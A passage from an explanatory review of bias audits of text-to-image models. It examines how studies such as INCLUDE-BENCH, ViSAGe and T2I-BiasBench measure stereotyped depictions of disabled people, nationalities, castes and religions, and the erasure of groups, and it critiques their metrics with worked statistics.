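The finding that wheelchairs dominate still stands, because an auditor can confirm it by looking at the images. The finding that stereotyped images are more faithful to their prompts is much weaker, because it depends on CLIP. A direct test would be to ask people, including disabled people, whether an image of someone in a blindfold or one of someone reading braille better fits "a blind person". If CLIP scored the blindfold image higher more often than people chose it, its scores would be biased towards the stereotype.

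### How over-represented are older white women?

Lichtenberg and colleagues also examined who the models draw as disabled. They labelled the apparent age, gender and race of the people in the images, then calculated an identity ratio for each combination:

identity ratio = share of the disability images / share of the baseline images

A ratio of 1 means that mentioning the disability does not change how often the combination appears. The ratio was 19.62 for older white women in images of mobility impairment. Older white women also had the highest ratios for "disabled" and "deafblind", while older white men were over-represented in images for "blind" and "impaired". The shares of young people fell the most.

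A ratio of 19.62 sounds as if older white women fill the images, but it doesn't show how many there are. Several very different results could produce it:

| Share of baseline images | Share of mobility images |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 19.6% |
| 5% | 98.1% |

The baseline share can't be higher than 5.1%, because otherwise the mobility share would exceed 100%. So the models rarely generate older white women when the prompt mentions no impairment, and that rarity accounts for part of the over-representation. If a developer made the baseline images more realistic by including more older women, the ratio would fall even if the images of disabled people stayed the same.

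Small baselines also make ratios unstable. If older white women made up 0.1% of the roughly 15,000 baseline images, about 15 images would show them, and chance alone would give the ratio a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 33. The real interval would be wider because images from the same prompt and model tend to resemble each other. Publishing both percentages alongside every ratio would solve most of these problems.

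An auditor also needs to know what ratio to expect. Disability becomes more common with age, so older people should appear more often in images of disabled people. In the Australian figures for 2022, people aged 65 and over were 42% of disabled people. The same figures imply that they were about 10% of people without a disability:

(0.171 × 0.477) / (0.171 × 0.477 + 0.829 × 0.850) ≈ 0.10

The realistic ratio for older Australians as a whole is therefore about 4. It would be higher for mobility impairment alone, since older disabled people are more likely to need mobility aids. The models' ratio of 19.62 is probably still too high, but much of its distance from 1 reflects a real difference between age groups. Lichtenberg and colleagues also report that non-white people are under-represented among the disabled people in the images, and nothing about ageing suggests that they should be.

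The models also gave men and women different roles. Disabled women more often appeared in domestic scenes such as cooking, cleaning and reading, while older white men more often appeared in cafés or doing sports. The ratio misses this difference because it only counts who appears.

### Scoring warmth and competence with CLIP

INCLUDE-BENCH applies the stereotype content model to images by using CLIP to compare each one with words for warmth and competence. An image scores high on warmth if its embedding is close to those of words such as "friendly", and high on competence if it is close to those of words such as "capable".

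Images for "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" scored lowest on both warmth and competence, especially when the prompt gave no context. The baseline images scored highest on competence, and images of people with sensory impairments fell in between. Within that middle group, images of deaf people scored highest on warmth and images of mute people scored lowest.

Adding a setting slightly raised the scores of the three lowest-scoring groups, and adding an activity raised their competence scores the most. Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest that an activity shows the person as an active participant or makes the disability less prominent. The prompts meant to reduce bias mostly raised warmth scores.

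For blind, deaf and deafblind people, competence fell further below the baseline for activities such as reading a book, listening to someone and sending messages. A sighted or hearing person might assume these activities are difficult for them, although many blind people read braille and deaf people routinely send text messages.

INCLUDE-BENCH scores were low for both warmth and competence, which conflicts with the warm-but-incompetent stereotype in Wu and Fiske's surveys. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that implicit tests, which infer attitudes without asking about them directly, have also shown low warmth. They suggest that people in surveys may hide negative views to seem kinder.

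That could be true, but sad faces are a simpler explanation. Surveys measure warmth by asking people whether a group's members are friendly and well-meaning. CLIP scores only the picture, and many text-to-image models draw disabled people looking unhappy. A picture of a sad man in a wheelchair could make viewers feel pity, which the stereotype content model links to high warmth, and still get a low warmth score because he isn't smiling.

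Smiling affects CLIP's scores. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 18,000 generated faces that varied in one attribute at a time, such as age, race, lighting or smiling. As a face went from a frown to a smile, CLIP matched it more closely with positive words. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did.

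When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on ordinary photographs, where expression, pose and lighting varied freely, the patterns they had found for different groups became much less clear. INCLUDE-BENCH doesn't control for these factors either. If a model draws disabled people with sadder faces and dimmer light, the warmth score will fall. The lower score would reflect a real difference in expression and lighting, not a judgement about disabled people's character.

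The low scores could also come from CLIP's own associations with disability. Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, tested these with photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, using 250 pictures for each group. They scored every photograph by comparing it with pleasant words and unpleasant ones:

score = average cos(image, pleasant words) − average cos(image, unpleasant words)

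They then divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation across all the images in both groups. People with physical disabilities had less pleasant associations than people without disabilities, by 1.25 standard deviations. For people with mental disabilities, the gap was 1.48.

A separate test listed the 15 words that CLIP associated most strongly with each group. For physical disability, 11 of the 15 were negative, starting with "paralyzed" and "crippled". For people without disabilities, only two were negative. "Paralyzed" can be a literal description, so its high rank isn't very surprising, but the list also included "uncaring", "unjust" and "inhumane", and a photograph of a wheelchair user gives no evidence for those.

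Part of the gap could still come from the photographs, since the pictures of disabled people may have been gloomier. But two other vision-language models, ALBEF and ViLT, showed almost no difference between people with and without physical disabilities. Their scores use a different scale, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable. Still, the contrast between a gap near zero and one of 1.25 standard deviations suggests that INCLUDE-BENCH might have reached different conclusions with a different scoring model.

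An auditor could separate these explanations by editing the images. Replacing the wheelchair in a generated picture with an ordinary chair, without changing the face, would show how much CLIP's score depends on the wheelchair. If the competence score rose sharply, that would mean the wheelchair itself had been lowering it. Changing only the expression would show how much of the low warmth score comes from sad faces. Until someone runs these tests, the scores show only that CLIP associates the images with less warmth and competence, not that the images depict disabled people as cold or incapable.

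### What Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge

Lichtenberg and colleagues say that SAM 3, Qwen3-VL and CLIP inherit biases from their training data, and that these biases can amplify skewed associations in captions, answers and embeddings. They also note that the benchmark doesn't cover every kind of disability or assistive technology, and that it includes a limited range of settings and activities.

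No disabled people labelled the images, which Lichtenberg and colleagues attribute to the size of the dataset. They accept that automated scores can miss subtle insults and stereotypes that depend on culture, and they plan to involve disabled people in future evaluations. Mack (2024) had involved disabled people two years earlier in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, through eight focus groups with 25 participants in total.

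The size of the dataset is a good reason not to label every image by hand, but people could still have checked a sample. At 30 seconds per image, one person could judge 400 images in a little over three hours. If 20 disabled people had each judged the same 400, Lichtenberg and colleagues could have measured how often the raters agreed and how well their judgements matched the scores for prompt fit, warmth and competence.

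## Checking images against recorded stereotypes of nations and regions

Clustering and captioning can show that a model keeps drawing the same things, but not whether those things match a stereotype people hold. Some auditors therefore start from stereotypes that researchers have recorded. They collect the stereotypes about a group, keep the ones a picture can show, generate images of the group, and check whether the listed features appear more often than unlisted ones. For example, if a model often draws Mexicans in sombreros and often draws them in blue shirts, only the sombreros match a recorded stereotype.

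### Building the list

Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) used language models to build *SeeGULL*, a large list of national stereotypes. They gave three models two known stereotypes at a time and had them generate similar ones, which produced almost 81,000 candidates. They ranked these by how distinctive each attribute was for one country within its region, and took the top 1,000 from each of eight world regions.

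Three people living in the region then judged whether each candidate was a common opinion in society, regardless of whether they agreed with it. At least one annotator recognised 7,750 of the candidates as stereotypes, but all three recognised only 1,171 of these, or about 15%. Annotators in North America recognised a different set of stereotypes about the same groups. An auditor's list of stereotypes therefore depends on whom the researchers ask and how much agreement they require.

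### How ViSAGe tests 135 nationalities

Many of these stereotypes concern character, which a picture can't easily show. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) therefore first had three annotators rate whether each of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes could appear in an image. The researchers kept the 385 that all three considered visible, which included "sombrero" but not "talkative". They also kept "poor", because a viewer can infer poverty from clothes or surroundings. All three annotators lived in the United States, though they identified with Asian, European and North American origins.

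The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 images for each of 135 nationalities, from three short prompts such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". Annotators, again based in the United States, saw each image with a mix of the visible stereotypes listed for that nationality and an equal number of random visible attributes that weren't on its list. Without being shown the nationality, they ticked every attribute they could see and drew boxes around the evidence.

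If an attribute came up n times for a nationality and the annotators ticked it k times, its likelihood is

L = k / n

The nationality's "stereotypical tendency" is then a ratio:

θ = average L of the listed stereotypes / average L of the random attributes

The stereotypes listed for Bangladesh include "poor" and "impoverished". "Poor" had a likelihood of about 0.5. With three annotators each judging 15 images, that would mean 22 or 23 ticks out of 45. The likelihood averaged 0.26 across all of Bangladesh's listed stereotypes, compared with 0.03 for the random attributes. A listed stereotype was therefore about seven times as likely to appear as a random attribute (the ratio is 7.38, though dividing the rounded figures gives about 8.7).

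Jha and colleagues take the 0.5 to mean that about half of the images showed poverty. It could also mean that nearly every image looked poor to some annotators and not to others. Because "poor" and "impoverished" mean almost the same thing, including both gives poverty extra weight in Bangladesh's average.

### What the ratios show

Across all nationalities, the listed stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as the random attributes. The published figures average roughly 12% for the stereotypes and 4% for the random attributes, so the typical listed stereotype was absent from most images. Poverty appeared in images of Bangladeshis much more often than the 12% average.

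The overall result is good evidence that the model's default depictions lean towards stereotypes people really hold. The ratios for individual countries are much shakier, as the South Asian ones show:

| Identity term | Listed stereotypes | Random attributes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 32% | 5% | 5.94 |
| Bangladesh | 26% | 3% | 7.38 |
| Pakistani | 17% | 9% | 1.88 |
| Indian | 15% | 1% | 12.08 |
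| Sri Lanka | 11% | 3% | 3.54 |
| Nepal | 3% | 4% | 0.62 |

Pakistani stereotypes appeared slightly more often than Indian ones, but India's ratio is more than six times as high. The gap comes entirely from the random attributes, which differ by country. A country's ratio falls if its random attributes include a common feature such as a hat. For 18 of the 105 groups with a published ratio, including Spain and Wales, the random attributes appeared more often than the stereotypes.

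Nepal appears twice in the results, as "Nepali" and as "Nepal", with opposite outcomes. The country is the same, so the difference must come from the terms, the attributes attached to them, or chance. With so few images, chance alone could produce a large difference. If 7 out of 15 images show a feature, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 25% to 70%.

The lists also differ greatly in length. About 30 nationalities have only one visible stereotype, and the researchers left these out of the ratios. Australians have the most, with 63, compared with 46 for Mexicans and 34 for Indians. The Australian list is probably long because SeeGULL took 1,000 candidates from each region, and Australia and New Zealand had a region largely to themselves, rather than because people stereotype Australians more.

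Some of the listed stereotypes are also true of many members of the group. "Brown" counts as a visible stereotype of Indians, so a model that gave Indians realistic skin tones would raise India's score without exaggerating anything.

Jha and colleagues also scored how offensive the images were, using SeeGULL's ratings of each stereotype, and found more offensive depictions for countries in Africa, South America and South East Asia. But they name Jordanians among the groups with the most offensive images, although Jordanian stereotypes had a likelihood of just 0.02. Their formula multiplies average offensiveness by likelihood, which should have kept Jordan's score low. A later normalisation step might explain this, but the ranking isn't safe to rely on until it's clear how.

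Replacing the annotators with automatic captions worked less well. Human annotators gave a high likelihood to only about 45% of the stereotypes that the software found in captions. For Indians, the software reported cows and elephants that weren't necessarily in the pictures.

### Do default images lean towards the stereotype?

The second part of ViSAGe measures what Jha and colleagues call "stereotypical pull", a model's tendency to produce stereotypical images even when the prompt is neutral or describes something else. They generated three sets of images per nationality: a default set ("a Bangladeshi person"), a stereotypical set ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and a non-stereotypical set ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They compared the sets by the average cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

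For Bangladesh, the default images had an average similarity of 0.9503 to the stereotypical images and 0.9238 to the non-stereotypical ones across all the attributes used. The difference of 0.0265 means the default leans towards the stereotype. The same was true for 121 of the 135 nationalities, far too many to be due to chance.

The abstract adds that the pull is more prominent for the Global South, meaning the generally poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Whether the numbers support this depends on which column one reads:

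| Nationality | Default to stereotype | Default to non-stereotype | Difference | Stereotype to non-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 0.9721 | 0.9498 | 0.0223 | 0.9370 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.9503 | 0.9238 | 0.0265 | 0.9099 |
| Sri Lankan | 0.9498 | 0.9247 | 0.0251 | 0.9023 |
| Pakistani | 0.9198 | 0.8991 | 0.0207 | 0.8733 |
| Canadian | 0.9444 | 0.8129 | 0.1315 | 0.8355 |
| Swiss | 0.8826 | 0.8344 | 0.0482 | 0.8267 |
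| United States | 0.8798 | 0.8404 | 0.0394 | 0.8004 |

In these examples, the lean towards the stereotype is larger for the three rich countries. But the last column shows that stereotypical and non-stereotypical images look more alike for the South Asian nationalities, so adding a word such as "rich" changes the picture less. In the examples Jha and colleagues print, the rich Bangladeshis look much like the poor ones, while rich and poor Swiss people are easy to tell apart.

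That is a serious failing because it gives users less control over how the model depicts Bangladeshis. But it differs from a default that leans towards a stereotype, and the word "pull" covers both. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because each nationality had its own attributes. Adding the same few words to every nationality would make the test fairer.

ViSAGe covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now very old. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) adds some evidence from later models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. It describes sombreros in images of Mexicans, and brightly coloured clothing and forehead marks in images of Indians, whose faces also looked very similar. Images of Americans were ethnically varied and relatively free of stereotypes, apart from some American flags. These are impressions from looking through the images, so they show that the old stereotypes still appear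 in newer models but not how common they are.

### Stereotypes in cars, houses and backgrounds

A list of stereotypes about people can miss stereotypes in how a model depicts their belongings and surroundings. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) had already shown this with Stable Diffusion. The prompt "a photo of an American man with his car" produced a shiny, new car, while prompts for an Ethiopian or Iraqi man with his car produced one in bad condition. Prompts for "an Iraqi man" could produce images of war, and prompts for "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished.

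Prompts that contradicted the stereotype didn't reliably remove it from the images. "An African man and his mansion" still produced a simple hut or a broken structure. With "A wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house didn't change. A lack of suitable photographs on the web can't fully explain this, because a Google image search for an African man and his mansion found an African man in opulent African-style clothes in front of an ornate house.

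The researchers also tested ordinary objects with no people in them. They generated 100 images of each object with no location in the prompt, then more with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added, and used CLIP to see which continent's images each of the first set most resembled. The closest match was North America for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors and armchairs, and 96% of kitchens. Europe wasn't among the options, so a European-looking kitchen would probably have counted as North American, but the figures do show that the default kitchen usually didn't look like the Asian or African ones.

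When Bianchi and colleagues prompted DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed the visibly disabled person listening to someone else, who appeared to be in charge. This did not happen when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Ertman later found a similar role reversal in DALL·E 3's images of doctors and patients.

Bianchi and colleagues chose striking examples to draw attention to the problem, so they give no rates for the car, house and meeting examples. ViSAGe's counts don't supply those rates, because none of its prompts asked for a car or a house. An auditor could combine the two approaches by generating a hundred images of "a Bangladeshi man with his car" and having annotators who don't know the nationality rate the car's condition.

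### Below the level of the nation

Prompts that name only a country can hide differences within it, even when the country is rich. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) used two models to generate images of US states and state capitals, then compared them with images for "USA" using a standard score for how much two sets of images differ. The "USA" images were closest to those of heavily urban places and far from those of desert, frontier and tropical places. When the prompt named a state or capital, the models often captured its character, so they had learned about this variety but didn't show it by default. The study examined images of places, so its results don't show how the models depict people from those places.

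*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study of how people are depicted. It defines exoticism as exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy, and keeping those features whatever else the prompt asks for. For example, a generator exoticizes Mexicans if it puts a sombrero on every one of them, even those playing football, though a sombrero on one Mexican might be reasonable.

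The prompts had the form "Person from X country doing Y activity". They covered 13 countries in the Global South, including India and Bangladesh, along with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The activities included hiking, cooking, taking a flight, getting groceries, playing sports and being at work. The main model was SDXL, with DALL·E 3 images for comparison.

For each country, they used CLIP to compare the activity images with images of "Person from X country". A high score means the picture changed little when the person was shown hiking or cooking dinner, which they interpret as a sign that the clothing doesn't suit the activity. The average score was 0.40 for the three Western countries and 0.74 for the other 13. India scored 0.70, Bangladesh 0.71 and Papua New Guinea 0.88.

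The pictures support this. Papua New Guineans appeared shirtless with face paint whatever they were doing, and Egyptians on flights wore the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. Americans were dressed for the activity, in whites for tennis and aprons for cooking.

As with other similarity scores, part of the gap could come from variety within each set. The model may draw Americans of many ethnicities but give Indians nearly the same face, as the OASIS researchers observed in other models. Comparing two separate batches of "Person from the USA" would show how much of the gap is unrelated to the activity. The sample size is also unclear, because the main text gives 25 images per prompt while the appendix describes 480 prompts run twice each, or 960 images in total.

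The method has one advantage over ViSAGe's because it measures whether a look persists, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what that look will be.

### Caste, religion and Northeast India

Ghosh and colleagues then looked at groups within countries. When they added "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, the images showed people in feathered headgear and other "traditional" dress for every activity. The people shown wore feathers even when the prompt asked for Indigenous Americans in caps.

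For India, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed in one identity. The caste pairs extend Ghosh's earlier audit to new situations. The images showed a Brahmin professor sitting in what looked like a classroom and a Dalit professor outdoors with students on the ground. In the temple images, the Brahmin was inside and the Dalit was outside, which matches the long history of upper-caste people barring Dalits from temples.

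The religious pairs contain some of the clearest errors. A Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap, but a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap instead. A Muslim bowler in the national cricket team also wore a skullcap, although many Muslim cricketers have bowled for India without one.

The images repeatedly showed people in red if they were from Northeast India, a region of eight states whose residents often face racist abuse elsewhere in the country. A university speaker from Nagaland and the people around them wore red, while the speaker from Delhi and the audience there wore many colours. A shop owner from Meghalaya wore a red shawl, and a conference attendee from Assam wore a red-patterned sweater vest.

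Ghosh and colleagues say they don't know why. They suggest the model may associate the region with China, but they have no evidence for this. They think a more likely explanation is that red is common in the region's traditional dress, though they leave that open too. If that is the reason, the model is applying a real feature of some people's clothing to everyone, including people dressed for a conference.

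All the Indian findings come from selected pairs of images. The researchers generated 25 Stable Diffusion images and one DALL·E 3 image for each prompt, but they don't report how many showed red clothes, skullcaps or Dalits outside temples. The examples are a good reason to do a proper count. For instance, software could measure how much of each outfit is red in images for every Indian state, which would show whether the Northeast differs from the rest of the country.

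### What the lists leave out

The method's main weakness is that a list of recorded stereotypes would not have led an auditor to look for red clothes unless someone had written that association down. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) gave seven image models prompts in 14 languages and checked the results against SeeGULL's visible stereotypes. For Finnish, for example, the list has only one entry, "sauna", which never appeared, so by that measure the images were free of Finnish stereotypes.

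The models did draw snowy forest. Trees appeared in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's images from Finnish prompts. Urman and colleagues found the same association in the way commercial services rewrote prompts set in Finland. The services added words such as "snow", "pine" and "birch", even to prompts about politics or advertising.

Holtermann and colleagues found the forests without using a list of recorded stereotypes. They asked a vision-language model to describe every image in detail, then searched the descriptions for words that were unusually common for one prompt language compared with the others. People checked 300 images and found that 96.4% of the terms the software had detected were correct. This approach can find a pattern nobody thought to record, though someone still has to decide whether it is a stereotype.

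Lists of recorded stereotypes have larger gaps for regions than for nations. Jha and colleagues compared SeeGULL with earlier lists and found that the three covering Indian or US states contained just 72 stereotypes in total. SeeGULL added identities from 50 US states and 31 Indian states, but ViSAGe used only the nationalities from SeeGULL.

Surveying more people uncovers many more stereotypes. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) used an open-ended survey of students at Indian public universities and found stereotypes about some 500 identity terms that two earlier methods, which covered about 27 terms in total, had missed. Some of the new stereotypes were very local. Only respondents in suburban South India mentioned the association between the Mangala caste and barbers, so a survey run in Delhi would probably have missed it.

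Regional labels also overlap with other identities. In *SAFARI* (2026), which collects stereotypes from communities in Sub-Saharan Africa, "Northerners" in Ghana can mean people from a region or a cluster of ethnic groups. An auditor who generates images of "a Northerner from Ghana" has to decide which meaning the images should represent.

Stereotype lists made for testing language models can leave out entries that an image audit needs. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists about 20 stereotypes for each of 85 Indian groups, including 30 regional identities. The project's sociologists removed neutral statements, such as that Sikhs wear turbans, because the aim was to test language models for harmful associations. The turban entry would be one of the most useful in an image audit, because turbans are easy to see and a model that puts one on every Sikh erases those who don't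 wear them.

Recorded stereotypes can also be hard to turn into pictures. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) started from two text collections that cover nationality, disability and other identities, but many entries distinguished the groups only by first names. It rewrote the usable entries as scenes and had two AI judges rate each image for stereotyping from 0 to 5. Auditors could use this method to test recorded disability stereotypes in the same way as national ones. But the judges are told which stereotype to look for, which could make them more likely to find it.

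Both a list of stereotypes and an open description would miss some harmful images. During a workshop for *Going PLACES*, participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

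## Measuring who is missing

To measure erasure, an auditor first has to decide what should have appeared, because even a full description of every image in a set wouldn't include what they all lack. The auditor then counts who appears in images from prompts that name no group. For prompts that do name a group, the auditor checks whether it is shown and, if not, what appears instead.

### Who appears when the prompt names nobody

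Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) ran an early test of this kind on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They wrote 136 prompts and generated 50 images from each. The base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others added a gender, one of six continents, one of 27 countries, or both a place and a gender. They then measured the average CLIP similarity between sets of images, as Ghosh later did for caste.

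| Images of "a person" compared with | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Man / woman / person of nonbinary gender | 0.64 / 0.59 / 0.41 |
| Europe / North America / Oceania | 0.71 / 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Latin America / Asia / Africa | 0.49 / 0.43 / 0.41 |
| USA / UK / Australia | 0.77 / 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Pakistan / India / Bangladesh | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.40 |
| Ethiopia / Papua New Guinea | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model's default person is a light-skinned Western man. The evidence for "light-skinned" and "Western" is good, because the gaps between places are large and the researchers confirmed them by eye. The evidence for "man" is weaker, because a gap of 0.05 doesn't show how many of the 50 people were women, and the researchers chose not to label anyone's gender, to avoid misgendering. The low nonbinary score is even harder to interpret. Nonbinary people have no particular look,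 so the score may only show that the model draws a distinctive look when given the word "nonbinary".

The continent prompts show which people represent a broad group in the images. Images of "a person from Asia" scored 0.73 for similarity to China and 0.72 to Japan, but only 0.50 to Pakistan, 0.49 to India and 0.42 to Bangladesh. Those three South Asian countries are home to nearly four in ten people in Asia.

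In Oceania, the scores were 0.77 for Australia, 0.74 for New Zealand and 0.31 for Papua New Guinea. Papua New Guinea also scored 0.31 when the prompt was "a person" with no place named, so adding "Oceania" brought the images no closer to Papua New Guineans. Ghosh and Caliskan overstate this when they call it the erasure of a majority, because Australia has more people than the rest of Oceania combined and few of them are Indigenous. But Papua New Guineans are roughly a quarter of the region's population, so a proportional set of 50 images would include about a dozen of them.

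Some women were also missing because Stable Diffusion's safety filter classified their images as too sexual. It replaced 17 of the 150 images of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru with black squares. On a separate detector's "sexy" scale, images of Venezuelan women averaged 0.77, compared with 0.39 for Indian women, 0.32 for American women and 0.16 for British women. An audit that drops the black squares will understate how sexualised the model's output was.

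Later counts support the finding about place. Gupta and Brown's classifier labelled only 0.7% of images as Indian across four generations of Stable Diffusion. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two compact open models, BK-SDM and Koala Lightning, and compared them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used five prompts, with about 100 images per prompt from each open model and 15 from Gemini. An AI model captioned every image, and software searched the captions for words about gender, ethnicity and objects.

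One prompt asked for a magazine cover with "the most beautiful person in the world". Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a white person 74% of the time, while Gemini's images were split fairly evenly among four ethnic groups. To score this, the researchers added up each group's distance from an equal share:

Σ |pⱼ − 1/k|

Here pⱼ is a group's share of the images and k is the number of groups. The paper lists six groups, including South Asian. With six groups and 74% white, the total can't be lower than about 1.15, but the reported total is 1.08, which fits five groups. Gemini's reported 0.33 fits 15 images split 5, 5, 3 and 2 among four groups. The calculation seems to have left out any group that never appeared, and a measure that does this can't detect erasure. Including Gemini's two absent groups at 0% would raise its score to 0.73.

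Jaiswal and colleagues also read any score above 1 as proof that a model exaggerates its training data. The formula compares the images with equal shares and never uses the training data, so the score can't show whether the model exaggerates it.

In 42% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for the surgery prompt, masks and gowns hid the doctor's gender. The model got the best bias score in the study as a result, and the researchers recommend asking for protective clothing to reduce bias. But covering every face would improve the score even if all the surgeons were men, so auditors should report "can't tell" as its own category.

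### Whether the named thing is in the picture

T2I-BiasBench has two measures of omission. The grounded missing rate covers things the prompt names:

GMR = images whose caption lacks at least one required keyword / all images

The implicit element missing rate has the same form but covers what the prompt only implies. For "An animal solving a puzzle in a laboratory", BK-SDM left out the puzzle in 84% of images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 37%, Koala Lightning in 11% and Gemini in 7% (one image in 15). The laboratory appeared in 60% of BK-SDM's images and all of Gemini's.

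Jaiswal and colleagues count the laboratory as an implied element, although it is in the prompt. They also count morning light as implied in a prompt that includes "soft morning sunlight". As they used it, the second measure therefore captures little about unstated expectations. A better example of an implied element would be Malayalam on the blackboard when the prompt mentions only a classroom in Kerala.

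Both rates also depend on which details the captioner mentions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was scored as leaving out the morning light 99% of the time, but morning and evening light look much alike, and a captioner may mention neither. The missing rate also rises with the number of keywords in the prompt. If each keyword independently appears in 90% of captions, the missing rate is 10% for a prompt with one keyword and 27% for a prompt with three.

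The benchmark's other target is "cultural collapse", meaning that a model reduces a varied culture to a few famous examples. The prompt was "People celebrating a festival in India." The main score is

CAS = S / (S + D + ε)

S counts stereotypical terms in the captions, D counts terms that indicate variety, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the captions contained only stereotypical terms. Koala Lightning scored 0.54, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.83, BK-SDM scored 0.93 and Gemini scored 1.00. All 15 of Gemini's images showed Holi or Diwali.

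A second score, the cultural accuracy ratio, is the share of images with at least one correct marker of an Indian festival. By the formula Jaiswal and colleagues give, a model that draws only Holi and Diwali scores a perfect 1, as Gemini did, although they write that such a model will score low. The ratio measures whether each image is right, so only the first score measures how much the set leaves out.

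Holi and Diwali are among India's biggest festivals, so any realistic set of images would include many of both. The problem is that Onam, Bihu, Durga Puja and Eid never appear. An auditor could show this omission more clearly by labelling the festival in each image and publishing the counts, which wouldn't depend on a list of stereotypical words.

Measuring replacement requires the same kind of counts, in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each identity that knowledgeable people recognise in the images. The table would show whether images prompted for Bangladesh are often recognised as Indian, as other studies have found. T2I-BiasBench would miss this because its ethnicity labels group Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis together as "South Asian".

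### What a count of zero shows

Gemini drew no other festival in 15 attempts, but that doesn't mean it never would. If a feature's true rate is p, the chance that n independent images all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a count of zero leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Images, none with the feature | True rate is probably below |
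|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger sets, 3 divided by the number of images is a good shortcut. Up to 18% of Gemini's festival images could therefore show something other than Holi or Diwali.

Whether the absence of a group from a set of images is evidence of erasure depends on how many of its members the auditor should have expected. Ghosh and Caliskan found no Indigenous people in their images of Americans. In the 2020 census, about 3% of Americans identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. At that rate, a set of 50 images would include no Indigenous people more than a fifth of the time, so the 50 images of "a person from the USA" are weak evidence of erasure. If the finding also covers the 150 images of American men, women and nonbinary people, the probability of finding none by chance falls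 well below 1%. But checkers may recognise people as Indigenous only if they have the dress or features the checkers expect, and the researchers call this erasure "less verifiable".

Disability seems much easier to test. The World Health Organization estimates that 16% of people have a significant disability. If the same were true of generated people, a set of 20 images of "a person" would include no one with a significant disability only 3% of the time. Finding none in 20 images would be fair evidence of under-representation, and finding none in 100 would be overwhelming evidence.

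But the 16% includes everyone whose disability a photograph wouldn't show. In an essay for the Mozilla Foundation, a writer describes taking life-saving medication since early childhood and realising only later in life that chronic health conditions counted as a disability under US law. That person belongs in the 16%, but a portrait wouldn't show their disability.

So the auditor needs the share of people with a *visible* disability, which is much smaller and not precisely known. Wheelchair users alone would make up about 1% of people. The table below shows how likely an auditor would be to find no disabled people in a realistic set, with 4% as an illustrative guess at the visible share.

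| Share of people with a visible disability | None in 20 images | None in 50 | None in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3% | 0.02% | Almost never |
| 4% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |

A picture's framing can lower the expected number further. A "front-facing photo" usually shows only the head and shoulders, which leaves out most wheelchairs, canes and prosthetic legs. Full-length pictures of people in streets and offices would make a fairer test, and a few hundred would be enough to detect a shortage if the visible share is around 4%. INCLUDE-BENCH has roughly 15,000 baseline images, enough to detect much smaller shortages.

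Using 16% as a target would create a different error, because a model could reach it only by giving visible signs of disability to far more people than have them in life. That would reinforce the idea that disability always shows. An auditor also cannot count invisible disabilities in images that show no signs of disability, because a generated person has no medical history beyond what the picture contains.

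### Disabilities that a picture may not show

Benchmarks mostly deal with this by leaving such conditions out. Tian and colleagues left chronic illness out of their similarity test for this reason. None of the seven disability labels in Lichtenberg and colleagues' INCLUDE-BENCH names autism, epilepsy, chronic pain or depression. T2I-BiasBench has no disability prompts at all. A developer could therefore improve a model's scores on all these benchmarks without changing how it depicts someone with epilepsy.

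In *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues (2025) studied what image models draw when a prompt names autism, an invisible condition. They gave 53 prompts about autism to five models in an initial round and to newer versions or replacements in a follow-up, which produced 582 images. A matching set of prompts, which left out the word "autistic" or asked about "neurotypicality" instead, produced another 265. The first author and one other member of the team are autistic.

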